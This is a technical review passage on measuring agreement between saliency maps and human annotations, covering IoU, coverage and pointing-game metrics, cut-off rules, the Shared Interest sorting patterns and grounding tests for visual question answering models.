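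Eye trackers record where a person looks while judging an image, so nobody has to be asked to mark a region. But a person may not use everything they look at. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research on radiologists' mistakes, which found that a radiologist can look straight at an abnormality and still not perceive it.

Text annotators usually come closer to marking reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven collections in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. Most of these markings are sufficient, meaning they contain enough evidence to reach the answer, but not all are comprehensive, meaning they contain all the evidence. Suppose a film review calls the film dull in five places and the annotator marks one. A map that highlights only the other four gets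 no credit, although each is as good a reason as the marked one. For some of the collections, DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark all the evidence in at least some of the test documents.

The instructions given to annotators also affect the measured agreement. In one collection, annotators judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a contradiction they had to mark words in both sentences, but when the answer was "neither" they could mark words only in the second. Under this rule, any saliency on the first sentence of a "neither" pair falls outside the marked region.

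Human annotators also disagree with each other. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' marks with the majority's, or with existing marks, using F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.87 for checking factual claims but only 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The 0.62 is probably too high, because each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority. A saliency map that scores 0.6 on those questions agrees with the majority about as well as an individual annotator does.

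### Which region to use when the prediction is wrong

When a prediction is wrong, the predicted label and the correct label could correspond to different regions of the image. Boggust and colleagues compare the saliency map for the predicted label with the box for the correct one. One of their photographs is labelled "moped", but the network predicted "church", and the map highlighted a church in the background. The agreement was very low, even though the network had recognised something that was in the picture.

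Another photograph shows two whippets sitting in a shopping cart. The correct label is "shopping cart", but the network predicted "whippet", and the map marked the dogs' faces. This is the same kind of error, since the network again identified a real object other than the labelled one. But the dogs are inside the box around the cart, so nearly all of the marked area counts as agreement. The measure gives opposite results for the two errors only because of where the unlabelled object was in each photograph.

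Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead used the boxes of the predicted class. They started with 1,500 photographs of everyday objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset and had to discard 99 because the predicted object had no box. This is reasonable for comparing saliency methods, which was their aim, but it would not work for detecting errors, because it discards every photograph in which the network predicts an object that is not there.

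Text has the same problem. In ERASER the marked words support the correct answer, so when a model gives a wrong answer, high agreement means that it relied on words that should have led it to the correct one.

### The formulas

Let G be the set of features in the reference region and S the set of salient features, with |G| and |S| for their sizes. Boggust and colleagues use three measures:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

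Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The numerator of each score is the number of features in both sets. IoU divides this by the number of features in at least one of the sets, so it equals 1 only if the sets are identical. Ground truth coverage is the share of the annotated region that the saliency map marks, and saliency coverage is the share of the marked features that lie in the region. In other fields, these two scores are called recall and precision, respectively.

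For text, DeYoung and colleagues combine the two coverages into the token-level F1, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

F1 = 2 × saliency coverage × ground truth coverage / (saliency coverage + ground truth coverage)

On a single input, F1 gives no information beyond IoU because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the map with the higher IoU also has the higher F1. The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, is another name for F1. DeYoung and colleagues also score whole passages, counting a passage as found if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5 and giving it no credit otherwise.

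Other measures use the map's values directly, without first turning it into a set. The pointing game asks only whether the highest value lies in G. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2016, chose it partly because it needs so little processing that it treats different kinds of map fairly. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed relevance mass accuracy, the share of all saliency that falls inside the region. If Eᵢ is the map's value for feature i, then

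Relevance mass accuracy = Σ_{i in G} Eᵢ / Σᵢ Eᵢ

The values must not be negative, or the share could exceed 1. Arras and colleagues also proposed relevance rank accuracy. If the region contains K features, this is the share of the K highest-valued features that lie inside it. The two measures tend to agree. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, computed both for a range of networks and saliency methods on chest X-rays and found a rank correlation of 0.92.

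A large region collects a large share of the saliency even if the map is uniform. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this with the lift, which is relevance mass accuracy divided by the region's share of the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1. (Chapagai and colleagues use a further measure, anatomical enrichment, for their chest outlines.)

### Three maps with the same IoU

In a hypothetical image of 100 cells, the reference region covers 20. Map A marks 8 cells, all inside the region. Map B marks 15, of which 10 are inside. Map C marks 50, including the whole region. Their IoUs are 8/20, 10/25 and 20/50, which all equal 0.40. For the lift, we assume that each map gives the same value to every cell it marks and zero to the rest.

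| Map | Cells marked | Inside region | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

The two coverages together distinguish the three maps, which IoU cannot do. Map A resembles an example from Boggust and colleagues in which a tractor's tyre was enough for the network to recognise the tractor. Map C is more like their streetcar example, where the map covered both the vehicle and the tracks. With map B, the network apparently used half of the object and a few things around it. An analyst worried about shortcuts would therefore have reason to look at C and perhaps B, but not A.

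The three maps also differ in the IoU they would get by chance. A map that marked 8 cells at random, the same number as A, would have an IoU of about 0.06 on average. With 50 random cells, the same number as C, it would be about 0.17. An IoU of 0.40 is therefore further above chance for A than for C.

In the pointing game, a randomly chosen cell has a 20/100, or 0.20, chance of being a hit. Real hit rates should also be compared with chance. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM scored 89% on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where objects filled 44% of the average image, and 20% on brain scans, where the outlined tumours filled about 3%. Grad-CAM thus did twice as well as a random point on the photographs and about six times as well on the scans. Even a perfect method could not have done much more than twice as well as chance on the photographs. Objects in ordinary photographs also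 tend to sit in the middle, so always pointing at the centre does well and a random point is too weak a baseline.

A loose box limits the IoU of a map that marks the object perfectly. If the object fills only 12 of the 20 cells in its box, such a map has an IoU of 12/20, or 0.60, and can improve only by marking background. Ground truth coverage has the same limit, but saliency coverage, relevance mass accuracy and the pointing game do not, since everything the map marks is inside the box. In the extreme case, the annotated region is a single click, and a map that marks 10 cells cannot have an IoU above 0.10.

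### Turning a map into a set

Except for methods that select whole features, saliency methods give every pixel or word a number, so IoU and the two coverages require a cut-off. There are several common rules for choosing it.

Boggust and colleagues cut gradient maps at one standard deviation above the map's mean, so the number of salient pixels varies from picture to picture. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues keep everything above half of the map's highest value. Otsu's method tries every cut-off and chooses the one that best separates the values into high and low groups. It always finds two groups, even when the values are nearly uniform. Another option is to keep the top n features, such as LIME's top five patches, or the top 10% of pixels.

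For beer reviews, Boggust and colleagues used the network itself to decide how many words to include in the salient set. Starting with the most salient word, they added words until the network, given only those words, repeated its original prediction with 85% confidence. The size of the set reflects how much evidence the network needed, but the method requires running the network on fragments of text unlike the reviews it was trained on.

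To see how much the rule matters, take another invented map of the same 100-cell image:

| Value | Cells inside region | Cells outside region |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 |

The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.30. The rules give the following results:

| Rule | Cells kept | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
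| Otsu's method | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half of the highest value | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top five cells | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

On the same map, the network seems to have used the whole object and a lot of background if the cut-off is set by Otsu's method, but only a small part of the object if the top five cells are kept. Relevance mass accuracy doesn't require a cut-off and comes to 13/22, or 0.59. The cell with the highest value is a hit whichever cut-off rule is used. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by computing precision and recall at every possible one and reporting the area under the resulting curve.

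The effect is just as large on real maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues thresholded maps from their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, and from several methods related to Grad-CAM at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the highest value. The table shows the average IoU in percent.

| Method | Brain scans: 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Photographs: 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 16.3 | 15.4 | 7.3 | 42.9 | 26.1 | 10.6 |
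| LayerCAM | 8.0 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 51.9 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.0 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 20.1 |

On the brain scans, SVD-Fusion CAM scores twice as high as LayerCAM at 0.3 and less than half as high at 0.7.

Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only if they come from the same saliency method and the same rule. Grad-CAM's connected blobs tend to score higher than the scattered pixels of plain gradients, regardless of what the network did. They also warn against keeping a fixed number of features when the regions vary in size. If only the top five cells are kept, IoU can't exceed 0.25 for the 20-cell region in the example above, but it can reach 1 for a five-cell region. Two photographs could get very different scores just because one object is larger.

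### Hits or overlap

Researchers disagree about which of these measures to use. In a July 2026 report on a model that answers questions about X-rays, Mall and colleagues call IoU and Dice "the wrong yardstick" for such maps. They argue that a map shows which regions influenced an answer, and that it can fall on the right part of the anatomy without tracing the edge of the lesion. They instead count a hit when the marked region falls within the radiologists' box.

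On X-rays with fractures, the hit rate was 78.7% and the model answered 90.2% of the questions correctly. On chest X-rays, the hit rate was 90.2% but only 61.2% of the answers were correct. Mall and colleagues conclude that on chest X-rays the model often uses the right place and still gets the answer wrong. The figures are consistent with this, since the answer was wrong in 38.8% of cases and the map missed in only 9.8%, so at least 29% of all cases combined a hit with a wrong answer. How remarkable the hits are depends on how much of each X-ray the boxes cover.

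Their interpretation of the fracture results is less convincing. They compare the map's misses to a radiologist's search errors, in which the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. But the map missed in 21.3% of these cases, and the answer was wrong in only 9.8%. So in at least 11.5% of cases, which is more than half of the misses, the map missed and the answer was still right.

A hit in the pointing game also depends only on where the map's highest value lies. If that value is on a lesion but nine-tenths of the saliency is on a hospital tag, the pointing game still records a hit, even though an analyst would want to find such a decision.

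Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours maps that cover the whole object, although a network may well rely on only part of it. Their own measures require only that most of the saliency, or most of the highest values, lie on the object. These measures address Mall and colleagues' complaint without reducing the map to a single point. Saliency coverage does much the same for a map that has already been thresholded.

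Other researchers report several measures, and the results can conflict. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, SVD-Fusion CAM had a higher hit rate (94.7% against 88.2%) but a much lower IoU (26.1% against 42.8%) than Grad-CAM++, another relative of Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the conflict to object size, because a diffuse map fills a large box better than a concentrated map does. When they kept only photographs in which the object covered less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM also had the higher IoU (33.3% against 25.4%).

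For a single decision, a hit or miss provides too little information, and IoU alone does not distinguish maps A, B and C. The two coverages, reported with the size of the region, are much more informative.

### Why one low score has several possible causes

Suppose a saliency map marks 10 cells, and only 2 of them fall in the annotated region of 20 cells. The IoU is 2/28, or 0.07. At least four problems could have caused this low score, and only one of them concerns what the network based its prediction on.

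A map may score low because the network used evidence outside the human annotation. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain scans, two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, took up similar shares of the image, but the median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling around them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network may have used this swelling, which is outside the outlines. If it did, the low-scoring maps correctly showed that the network was using a genuine sign of disease.

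Their results for pituitary tumours suggest that a low score can come from the map instead. These tumours covered 1.4% of the scan on average, which is less than one cell of the network's final 8 by 8 grid. Their method had a hit rate of 7.3% with that grid alone and 27.7% when they added a finer grid from an earlier layer. The network and the scans were the same, so the coarseness of the map caused at least part of the low score. Akter and colleagues' low hit rate for pituitary tumours may have had a similar cause.

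A map can also show little saliency in a place the network used. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in video classifiers that process their input in a series of blocks. A patch of the video gets a low value if no block contributes evidence from it, but also if some blocks contribute evidence for the label and others contribute evidence against it, because these contributions cancel when the method adds them up.

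Low agreement is sometimes the result of a faulty annotation. Boggust and colleagues sorted beer reviews by agreement for a researcher who had helped develop a saliency method on the same reviews. The researcher found incomplete or incorrect annotations among the correct predictions whose salient words all lay outside the annotated sentences. The researcher had never noticed such errors in the original analysis, which involved skimming a long unsorted file.

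The fourth possibility is a badly chosen cut-off. In the invented map above, keeping five cells instead of twenty lowered the IoU from 0.60 to 0.25, even though the network, the saliency method and the annotation stayed the same.

The score is calculated only from the two sets, so the same 10 cells and the same region give 0.07 whichever of these caused the mismatch.

Baniecki and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment on chest X-rays. They were responding to a 2022 benchmark in which Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines and blamed the low agreement on the saliency methods. Baniecki and colleagues thought the network might be responsible. They trained a network the way Saporta and colleagues had, then gave two copies of it further training, which rewarded Grad-CAM maps inside the radiologists' outlines for one copy and outside them for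 the other.

| Condition | Version | Classification AUROC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | trained towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | trained away from it | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened centre of the chest | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | trained towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | trained away from it | 0.87 | 0.00 |

All the saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, and the versions of the network were about equally accurate within each condition, but the hit rate for a widened chest centre ranged from 0 to 0.93. For a collapsed lung, the hit rate was 0.11 on the original network and 0.58 on another network of the same design. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that Grad-CAM does not work on X-rays. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such comparisons mainly assess the network, and that one should evaluate a network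 and its saliency method as a unit.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The additional training acted directly on the Grad-CAM maps, and a network can learn to move its map without changing what it relies on, since evidence can move within the final grid while the score stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that a low hit rate need not be caused by the saliency method. It does not show that the three versions had different reasons for their decisions, because agreement can change when only the maps have changed.

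Researchers can rule out some causes of disagreement by generating the images. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions such as what colour a particular object is. The program that generates each scene also supplies the object's exact outline, which eliminates annotator error. The grey surface contains no information about the answer, so if the network answers correctly and the map still marks that surface, the map is most likely wrong.

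Photographs and X-rays offer no such guarantee, but an analyst can still investigate the low score by changing one thing at a time. Trying other cut-offs takes very little effort. The analyst can also try a second saliency method, ask a second annotator, or cover the marked region in a copy of the image, each of which tests a different explanation.

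## Sorting single predictions by agreement and correctness

A low agreement score suggests that a correct prediction may have relied on a shortcut, while for a wrong prediction it may hint at the cause of the error. Boggust and colleagues therefore sort each prediction by both its agreement with the human annotation and its correctness. Their method, Shared Interest, is the main example of using agreement scores to interpret individual decisions.

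### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues used three kinds of data. The photographs were ImageNet pictures of dogs and vehicles with bounding boxes. They classified these with a pretrained ResNet-50 and explained each prediction with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies of the picture. The medical images were of skin lesions, with an outline of each lesion. They trained their own ResNet-50 to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 82.2%.

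The texts were beer reviews in which the reviewer rated aroma, appearance, palate and taste on a scale from 0 to 1. A network predicted the rating for an aspect, and a prediction within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating counted as correct. The reference region was the sentences about that aspect. The saliency maps came from Integrated Gradients and from sufficient input subsets (SIS), which looks for a small set of words that is enough for the network to make the same prediction.

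Each prediction gets an IoU, a ground truth coverage (the share of the annotated region that the map marks) and a saliency coverage (the share of the marked features that lie inside the region). Four combinations of these scores, each with a right or a wrong prediction, give eight patterns:

| Scores | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | human aligned | confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | sufficient subset | insufficient subset |
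| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | context dependent | context confusion |
| Low IoU | sufficient context | distractor |

A photograph of a trailer truck is human aligned, because the network named it correctly and the map covered almost the whole box. The tractor that the network recognised by its tyre is a sufficient subset, and the streetcar with its tracks is context dependent. A snowmobile that the network recognised from a helmet is an example of sufficient context. Helmets and snowmobiles often appear together, but a network that depends on the helmet could miss a snowmobile parked without a rider. Similarly, a network correctly predicted the aroma rating in a beer review from the word "zilch", which the reviewer had used about the taste. Boggust and colleagues suspect that ratings of different aspects are correlated, so a remark about one helps predict another.

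The definitions overlap. IoU can never exceed either coverage, so a prediction with low ground truth coverage also has a low IoU. The tractor therefore meets the definitions of both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context". The examples suggest that Boggust and colleagues use "sufficient context" and "distractor" only for maps that lie almost entirely outside the annotated region, where both coverages are low. Predictions with middling scores, such as map B in the earlier comparison of three maps, fit none of the patterns well.

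### What the error patterns suggest

In a confuser, the map closely matches the annotated object but the network gives the wrong label. ImageNet labels one such photograph "moped", but the network predicted "motor scooter". The categories are so similar that the label is as doubtful as the prediction. In another case, a beer reviewer described the aroma in entirely positive terms but rated it only 0.6. The network relied on nearly all of those words and predicted a higher rating. Boggust and colleagues attribute both errors to imprecise labels.

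An insufficient subset suggests that the network relied on too small a part of the object. In one photograph, it predicted "dalmatian" because of a small patch of black and white spots. In a review, it relied on the words "vague" and "odor" and predicted an aroma rating of 0.3. The reviewer had given 0.6, probably because of the "caramel malt" and "noble hops" in the same passage.

A distractor suggests that the network relied on another part of the input, often a second object. In the ImageNet example, this was the church behind the moped. In one review, the sentence about the smell was favourable, but the network predicted a poor aroma rating from "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" in other sentences.

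Context confusion suggests that the network used the right object but the surroundings led it to the wrong label. It labeled a photograph of a trailer truck next to a field "harvester" and one of a keyboard on a person's lap "laptop".

These readings are plausible for the examples, but the patterns only describe where the map lies relative to the annotation, and different causes can produce the same pattern. Agreement is low for the photograph that the network labelled "arctic fox" because it used the snow as a shortcut. It is also low for the moped in front of the church, although the church was really in the picture and only lacked a label. The two whippets in the shopping cart count as an insufficient subset, although the network recognised the dogs and did not base its decision on too small a part of the cart. An analyst who took the pattern's name literally might try to make the network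 use more of the cart, which would not address the problem that ImageNet allows only one label per picture.

### Wrong answers with high agreement

Confusers are perhaps the most useful of the error patterns, because they often point to a problem with the label rather than the network. If the map is faithful and closely matches the annotated object, neither the background nor a second object elsewhere misled the network. Either the label and the network's answer both fit the object, or the network cannot tell two similar things apart. Ambiguous labels are a known problem in ImageNet, so it makes sense to check a confuser's label before trying to repair the network.

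High agreement does not prove that the label is wrong, though. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) sorted predictions in a similar way, using a network that classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Three people judged the saliency maps for 750 test photographs, and the majority decision replaced a calculated overlap. A map was "reasonable" only if the highlighted area contained the details needed to classify the person and no unrelated details.

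Gao and colleagues compared four versions of the network, each trained further with a different number of hand-corrected maps. The table shows the two extremes, one version that had only ordinary further training and one that also learned to match 295 corrected maps.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | Training on corrected maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
| Right, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
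| Wrong, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

Errors fell only from 134 to 128, but the number with a reasonable map almost tripled. Both versions were tested on the same photographs and labels, so faulty labels cannot explain the increase. Gao and colleagues suggest that such errors may occur because the training data contained too few similar pictures. As in Baniecki and colleagues' experiment, the training may also have changed the maps more than the basis for the network's predictions, which would fit the small change in accuracy.

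Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, also make errors of this kind. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the regions people had marked as evidence for the answer with attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next processing step. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received much more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. In one case, the model wrongly connected the word "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

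Liu and colleagues then highlighted in the picture the regions with the most deep-layer attention and asked the model again. Accuracy improved without retraining, which suggests that many of the original errors came from the model, not the labels. The attention patterns alone would be weaker evidence, because researchers dispute how faithfully attention reflects a model's reasons.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a similar result for pictures in which the correct answer is not in doubt. The paper used counterfactual images, such as animals with three legs, and asked models to count. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attended to the altered detail but still gave the wrong number, apparently because it had memorised what such animals normally look like. These errors would look like confusers under an agreement score based on attention, although the labels were correct.

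### Three case studies

Boggust and colleagues tried their method in three case studies. In the first, they spent 30 minutes with one dermatologist, who looked at examples of each pattern from the melanoma classifier. The human-aligned images gave the dermatologist some trust in the network ("obviously it does a pretty good job"). The context-dependent images, where the network had also used the skin around the lesion, interested the dermatologist because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. The sufficient subset images worried the dermatologist somewhat, because the network had not used parts of the lesion with meaningful signs of cancer.

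In many images, the network had relied on skin far from the lesion or on artefacts in the photograph. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few such cases, but there were so many that they concluded, "I would discard the model". The artefacts occurred only in the dataset's benign images, so they were enough to predict "benign" there, but in a clinic they could also appear next to a malignant lesion.

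Boggust told MIT News that the dermatologist had reached a confident decision in about half an hour, but that does not show the decision was right. Nobody else judged the same network from unsorted images for comparison, and a list that contains only one pattern can make that pattern seem more common than it is. The decision also depended on how many predictions were badly grounded, so it gives little evidence of how far to trust the sorting of any one of them. The argument about the artefacts is stronger, because anyone can check it by counting how often the artefacts appear in benign and malignant images.

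In the second case study, a researcher who had helped to develop SIS spent 45 minutes looking at beer reviews annotated for appearance. Most reviews had high saliency coverage, which reassured the researcher that the selected words generally came from the right sentences. However, SIS is designed to select few words, and a small set can easily have high saliency coverage but low ground truth coverage. The large number of subset patterns may therefore reflect the saliency method as much as the network.

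Sorting the reviews still revealed problems that the researcher had missed or been slower to notice. In some reviews, the network had correctly predicted the appearance rating from the single word "beautiful", which could just as well describe another aspect of the beer. In others, similar general praise had led to a wrong prediction. The faulty annotations mentioned earlier were found among correct predictions with no overlap. Wrong labels and wrong reference regions thus tend to appear in opposite corners of the table, because a wrong label can turn a sound decision into a confuser and a wrong reference region can make one look like sufficient context.

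The third case study had no outside participant. Boggust and colleagues used one photograph of an otterhound and a person, and computed a plain-gradient map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A user draws a region, and the program lists the categories whose maps overlap it most.

| Region drawn | Top three categories |
|---|---|
| Dog's face and body | leonberg, great pyrenees, malamute |
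| Dog's head | saluki, Afghan hound, basset |
| Dog's snout | saluki, Old English sheepdog, Sealyham terrier |
| Person's hat | sombrero, cowboy hat, bonnet |
| Person's hand | cleaver, space bar, notebook |
| Stone wall | cliff, cliff dwelling, promontory |

The results are sensible, and the result for the hand suggests that the network may use hands to recognise the things people hold. But "otterhound", the correct label, is not among the top three for any part of the dog, so the list does not show what the network would predict. Boggust and colleagues also used the absolute values of the gradients, so a pixel can be bright on the map for "cleaver" whether brightening it in the image would raise or lower the "cleaver" score. Testing whether the network uses hands in this way would require covering the hand in pictures of cleavers and checking whether the prediction changes.

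### How much the patterns depend on the settings

Boggust and colleagues found the eight patterns through repeated rounds of qualitative analysis. They sorted and examined predictions, drafted definitions, and then checked that the patterns also appeared with other datasets and networks. An appendix shows an example of each pattern for six saliency methods. These examples are limited support, because the four combinations of scores cover most of the ways two regions can overlap, so almost any method will produce some examples of each pattern in a large enough collection.

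They advise choosing the values for "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores rather than fixing them in advance, because scores vary with the saliency method and with the rule that turns the map into a set. So the pattern assigned to a photograph can depend on which other photographs are in the collection.

The rule for choosing the salient set can have a larger effect. The invented map of 100 cells in the previous section had a ground truth coverage of 1.00 and a saliency coverage of 0.50 under Otsu's method. When only the top five cells were kept, the figures were 0.25 and 1.00. Suppose the prediction was wrong and 0.50 counts as low. Under Otsu's method, the error is classed as context confusion, so the surroundings seem to have caused it. With the top five cells, it is classed as an insufficient subset, so the network seems to have used too little of the object. The two diagnoses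 call for opposite remedies for the same network and picture.

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool that uses the four groups from Gao and colleagues' study and lets the user choose among three definitions of a reasonable map. Under the strict definition, the map may include only relevant objects. Under the moderate one, most of it must be on relevant objects, and under the relaxed one, any overlap is enough. If a map covers a person and a bicycle but only one of them is relevant, it is unreasonable under the strict definition and reasonable under the relaxed one. DeepFuse also detects the objects automatically, which saves annotation work, but the detector's mistakes can also cause a low score.

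The choice of saliency method also matters. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) applied the three scores to 100 ImageNet photographs for which earlier researchers had collected the regions people considered important. They used four networks and two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions. The table shows the average IoU.

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
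|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Of the four networks, Swin-T's saliency maps agreed best with human annotations when made with Grad-CAM and worst when made with XRAI. The choice of method can also change the ranking for a single picture. All four networks correctly recognised an African elephant, but Swin-T had the highest IoU with Grad-CAM and EfficientNet had the highest with XRAI. Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it used only 100 photographs, but a drop from 0.264 to 0.079 is large enough to move many predictions from one pattern to another.

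Boggust and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of their method, Shared Interest. First, it requires human annotations, which real-world data rarely have. They argue that understanding a model is important enough to justify collecting some, from a few examples for exploratory work to a whole dataset before a critical deployment. Second, the annotations may mark the labelled object and not the evidence a person would use. Boggust and colleagues hope for richer annotations in future. Third, saliency maps may not accurately reflect how the network makes its predictions. They respond that Shared Interest works with any saliency method and will improve as those methods do. They also consider faithfulness a separate issue, because even a perfect saliency method would produce too many maps to inspect one by one.

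That last reply is convincing if the aim is to decide which predictions to look at first, since even a rough sorting can save a lot of time, as it did for the SIS researcher. It is less convincing if the pattern is meant to explain an error, because an unfaithful map can put the prediction in the wrong group. How often this happens is unknown. Boggust and colleagues do not report how many predictions fell into each pattern, and neither they nor the later studies counted how often the cause suggested by a pattern was the true one. One could measure this by sampling predictions from each pattern, checking their labels, covering the suspected regions and recording how many of the suggested causes are correct.

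### Sorting answers to questions about pictures

A model that answers questions about pictures can also be right because it guessed the answer from the question alone. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (visual question answering), Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) developed a way of sorting answers that can detect this without a saliency map. The models they studied receive a picture as a list of detected objects, so it is easy to remove some objects and ask the question again.

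Each question is put to the model three times: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only irrelevant ones. The answer counts as grounded if it stays the same with the relevant objects and changes with the irrelevant ones:

grounded = (A_all = A_rel) and (A_all ≠ A_irrel)

Suppose the question is what colour the bus is, and the model answers "red". If it still answers "red" when it receives only the bus, but "blue" when it receives everything except the bus, the answer is grounded. If it answers "red" without the bus too, the answer is not grounded. Predictions are then sorted into four groups by whether they are grounded and whether they are correct. The method doesn't need a cut-off between high and low scores, but it does need cut-offs for which detected objects match the annotated ones.

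Reich and colleagues applied the test to more than 100,000 questions from the GQA dataset, whose pointers to the relevant objects were generated automatically. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group for four of the models.

| Model | Right, grounded | Right, not grounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 15.8 | 42.2 | 9.7 | 32.3 |
| OSCAR+ | 20.4 | 49.6 | 6.0 | 24.1 |
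| MMN | 21.9 | 46.3 | 5.9 | 25.9 |
| VLR | 24.6 | 32.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 |

OSCAR+, the most accurate model, gave the right answer 70% of the time, but about seven in ten of its right answers were not grounded. VLR, which looks up the answer in a structured description of the scene, was right less often but had more grounded answers.

On a smaller version of the dataset, 17.5% of UpDn's answers were grounded, but 77.6% would have been if Reich and colleagues had left out the run with irrelevant objects. So for about 60% of the questions, the model gave the same answer with all the objects, only the relevant ones, and only the irrelevant ones. An agreement score could easily fail to show this, because a saliency map ranks the parts of a picture even if the picture hardly affected the answer.

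Reich and colleagues also checked whether other measures of importance ranked the annotated objects highest. With UpDn's attention weights, the match was 60.9% for grounded answers and 26.6% for the rest. With Grad-CAM, it was 10.4% and 8.5%. Sorting the same answers by Grad-CAM agreement would therefore have produced very different groups.

Grounded answers were only modestly more likely to be right on ordinary test questions. UpDn was right 57% of the time when its answers were grounded and 53% when they were not (1.35 and 1.11 right answers for every wrong one). The gap was wider on questions chosen so that the usual guesses no longer worked, where about 44% of grounded answers and 30% of ungrounded ones were right. Reich and colleagues' explanations for the wrong but grounded answers resemble those for confusers. The dataset may accept only "man" where "boy" or "person" would also do,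 or the model may have received a poor description of the object.

The test can wrongly count an answer as not grounded. If a question is about one footballer's jersey, his teammates in the same jersey remain among the irrelevant objects, and the model can give the same answer from a teammate's jersey. As with deletion tests, an answer may also change only because the altered input is unlike the training data.

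*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) uses the same measure throughout, and several benchmarks from 2026 combine grounding and correctness in other ways. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covered the relevant area of X-rays that models had interpreted correctly, and counted an answer as grounded if it then changed. Of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, 105 changed and 247 did not. The model had been slightly less confident in the grounded answers (97.9% on average) than in the others (99.7%), and the other systems showed the same tendency, so confidence cannot replace this kind of sorting. The test may partly cause this difference, though, because less probable answers are easier to change.

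An unchanged answer also does not prove that a model ignored the image. In the same study, a reference system that uses only the image kept 403 of its 430 right answers when the area was covered. It may have used other parts of the X-ray.

*VISTAQA* (2026) requires models to answer 1,157 questions and identify the region that supports each answer, and it accepts a response only if both are valid. This is stricter than scoring the answer alone, but the pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a lucky guess with the wrong region from a wrong answer with the right region.

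*Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses questions about aerial and satellite images to check whether the region a model supplies supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied supporting evidence for 92.8% of its correct answers but only 58.9% of all its answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B counted objects, its regions matched the number it stated in 72.4% of cases, but the number was also correct in only 50.7% of cases. In more than a fifth of cases, the model miscounted and marked regions that matched its wrong count.

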